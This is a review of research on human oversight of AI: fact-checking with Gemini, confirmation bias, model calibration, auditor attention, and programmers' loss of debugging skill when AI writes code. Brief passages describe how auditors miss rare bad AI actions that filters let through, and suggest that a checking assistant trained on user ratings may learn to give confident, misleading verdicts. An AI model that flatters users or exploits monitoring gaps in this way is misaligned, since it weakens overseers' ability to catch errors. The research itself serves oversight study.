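Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a kind of help that avoided this problem, at least for a while. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. People were right 75.1% of the time on average, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. The AI was much less accurate when it was unsure, so the researchers accepted its confident verdicts and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those, a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

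They then tried nine forms of help on the uncertain sentences. Showing people the AI's search results and quotations from web pages raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they would have without help. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. If overall accuracy had stayed at the unaided 69%, people would have been right on only about 44% of the sentences the AI got wrong.

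With quotations alone, people had to reach their own verdict. This may also explain a less encouraging result in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Participants who saw GPT-4's answer and then researched it online became more confident in it, even when it was wrong. In another experiment in the paper, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong but did not improve accuracy overall. Evidence seems to help more before people favor an answer, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

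With quotations, people and the AI together reached 91.3% accuracy, making 29% fewer errors than the AI alone. Some of the last two percentage points probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided people from the same pool averaged 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and combining their votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 90.3%. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

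The approach also depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. In Xu and colleagues' study, people were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 8.9% of questions. Referring exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to 77.8%, but referring questions based on the model's confidence raised it only to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

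### Whether experts or novices gain more

None of these experiments gave the same help to both experts and novices in a subject, so they can't show which group gains more. The closest evidence is the DeepMind result that help stopped working once people had practised. Those people had become better at checking facts, but they weren't specialists in the sentences' subjects. In the debate experiment, people who were less confident beforehand improved by about four points more than the others, but that difference could easily be chance.

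Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who talked to a model did better than people alone or the model alone. They concluded that people probably did well partly by answering what they already knew and trusting the model on the rest. Expertise could also matter because specialists know more things that the model doesn't and so can correct it more often, but this advantage shrinks as models learn more.

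Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which non-specialists use AI help to judge research. The test could settle the question if specialists got the same help and the researchers randomly varied what form it took.

### Limits that expertise does not remove

*AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the AI Security Institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, identifies lack of expertise as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. The others are biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

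Bias affects experts as well as novices. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, point out that an irrelevant third option can change which of two answers a person prefers, and that seeing a number beforehand can skew an estimate. Developers train models on such preferences, so the models may learn the distortions too. Contested values are a separate problem. An expert may be able to predict how often a model will give blunt medical advice, but that prediction doesn't settle how blunt the advice should be.

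The most practical limit is the auditor's attention. AISI describes auditors who must catch the rare bad action in a stream of AI actions that are nearly all harmless. If one action in 1,000 is bad and each takes a minute to check, an auditor will work for about 17 hours on average to find each bad action, and may well have stopped concentrating by the time it appears. Automatic filters can shorten the stream, but then the auditor never sees any bad actions the filters miss.

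Developers could also make checking worse by giving users the help they prefer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even when these make them less sceptical. A checking assistant trained on its users' ratings might learn to offer confident verdicts, the kind of help that misled people in DeepMind's study.

### Whether people learn while AI does the work

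The DeepMind raters improved with practice, so a laboratory can train people to check at least some kinds of AI work. But people may learn less when AI does the work for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial at Anthropic.

Researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

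The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the available marks (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%). They didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was widest on debugging, the skill people most need for checking AI-written code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

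Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
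| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. It seems people can use AI and still learn, provided they keep trying to understand the work. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers. The instructions also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which encouraged people to hand the work to the AI. Someone who expected to use Trio for years might have behaved differently.

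Other studies mostly point the same way, but none repeats this design. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who chose AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked for help. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Users whose records showed stronger signs that AI was replacing practice improved more slowly, except those who also appeared on elite contest rosters. These elite competitors may use AI in addition to practising.

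However, in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had learned with an AI code generator did as well on a test a week later as those who had learned without one. Their training also included changing code by hand, which may have kept them practising. The customer-support workers who had followed their assistant's suggestions also stayed faster during outages. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the largest datasets on AI use don't measure learning, and the experiments that measure it have at most about a thousand participants. It is still uncertain how much skill people lose over months or years.

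### Training new alignment researchers

Anthropic presents the trial as relevant to oversight because people will need coding skills to catch errors when AI does high-stakes work. That is reasonable for the code in alignment experiments, but extending it to alignment expertise in general is an inference. The trial measured what people remembered about one software library after less than an hour, whereas alignment researchers take years to learn which results to distrust and which assumptions several papers share.

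The loss could be larger in alignment. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because people can hand over work without thinking about what to ask, and newcomers to alignment now have agents that run whole experiments. The loss could also be smaller, because a newcomer with agents can see the results of 50 experiments in the time it once took to run one. If judgement comes mainly from seeing how ideas turn out, those extra results could speed up training.

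Many people want to enter the field. The first funding round of the Alignment Project, which AISI runs, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and AISI funded 60. These figures don't show whether the rest lacked skill or the project lacked money. Bringing in new researchers also takes experts' time. AISI's staff helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans, and expert reviewers then assessed the plans.

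Fellowships could directly test whether the inference from programming holds for research. A programme could randomly assign half its fellows to write and debug their first few experiments themselves, while the others used agents from the start. Six months later, both groups would look for planted flaws in agents' research, first without AI help and then with it. If the fellows who had used agents found as many flaws as the others, laboratories would have much less reason to fear that automation will leave them without people who can check AI work.
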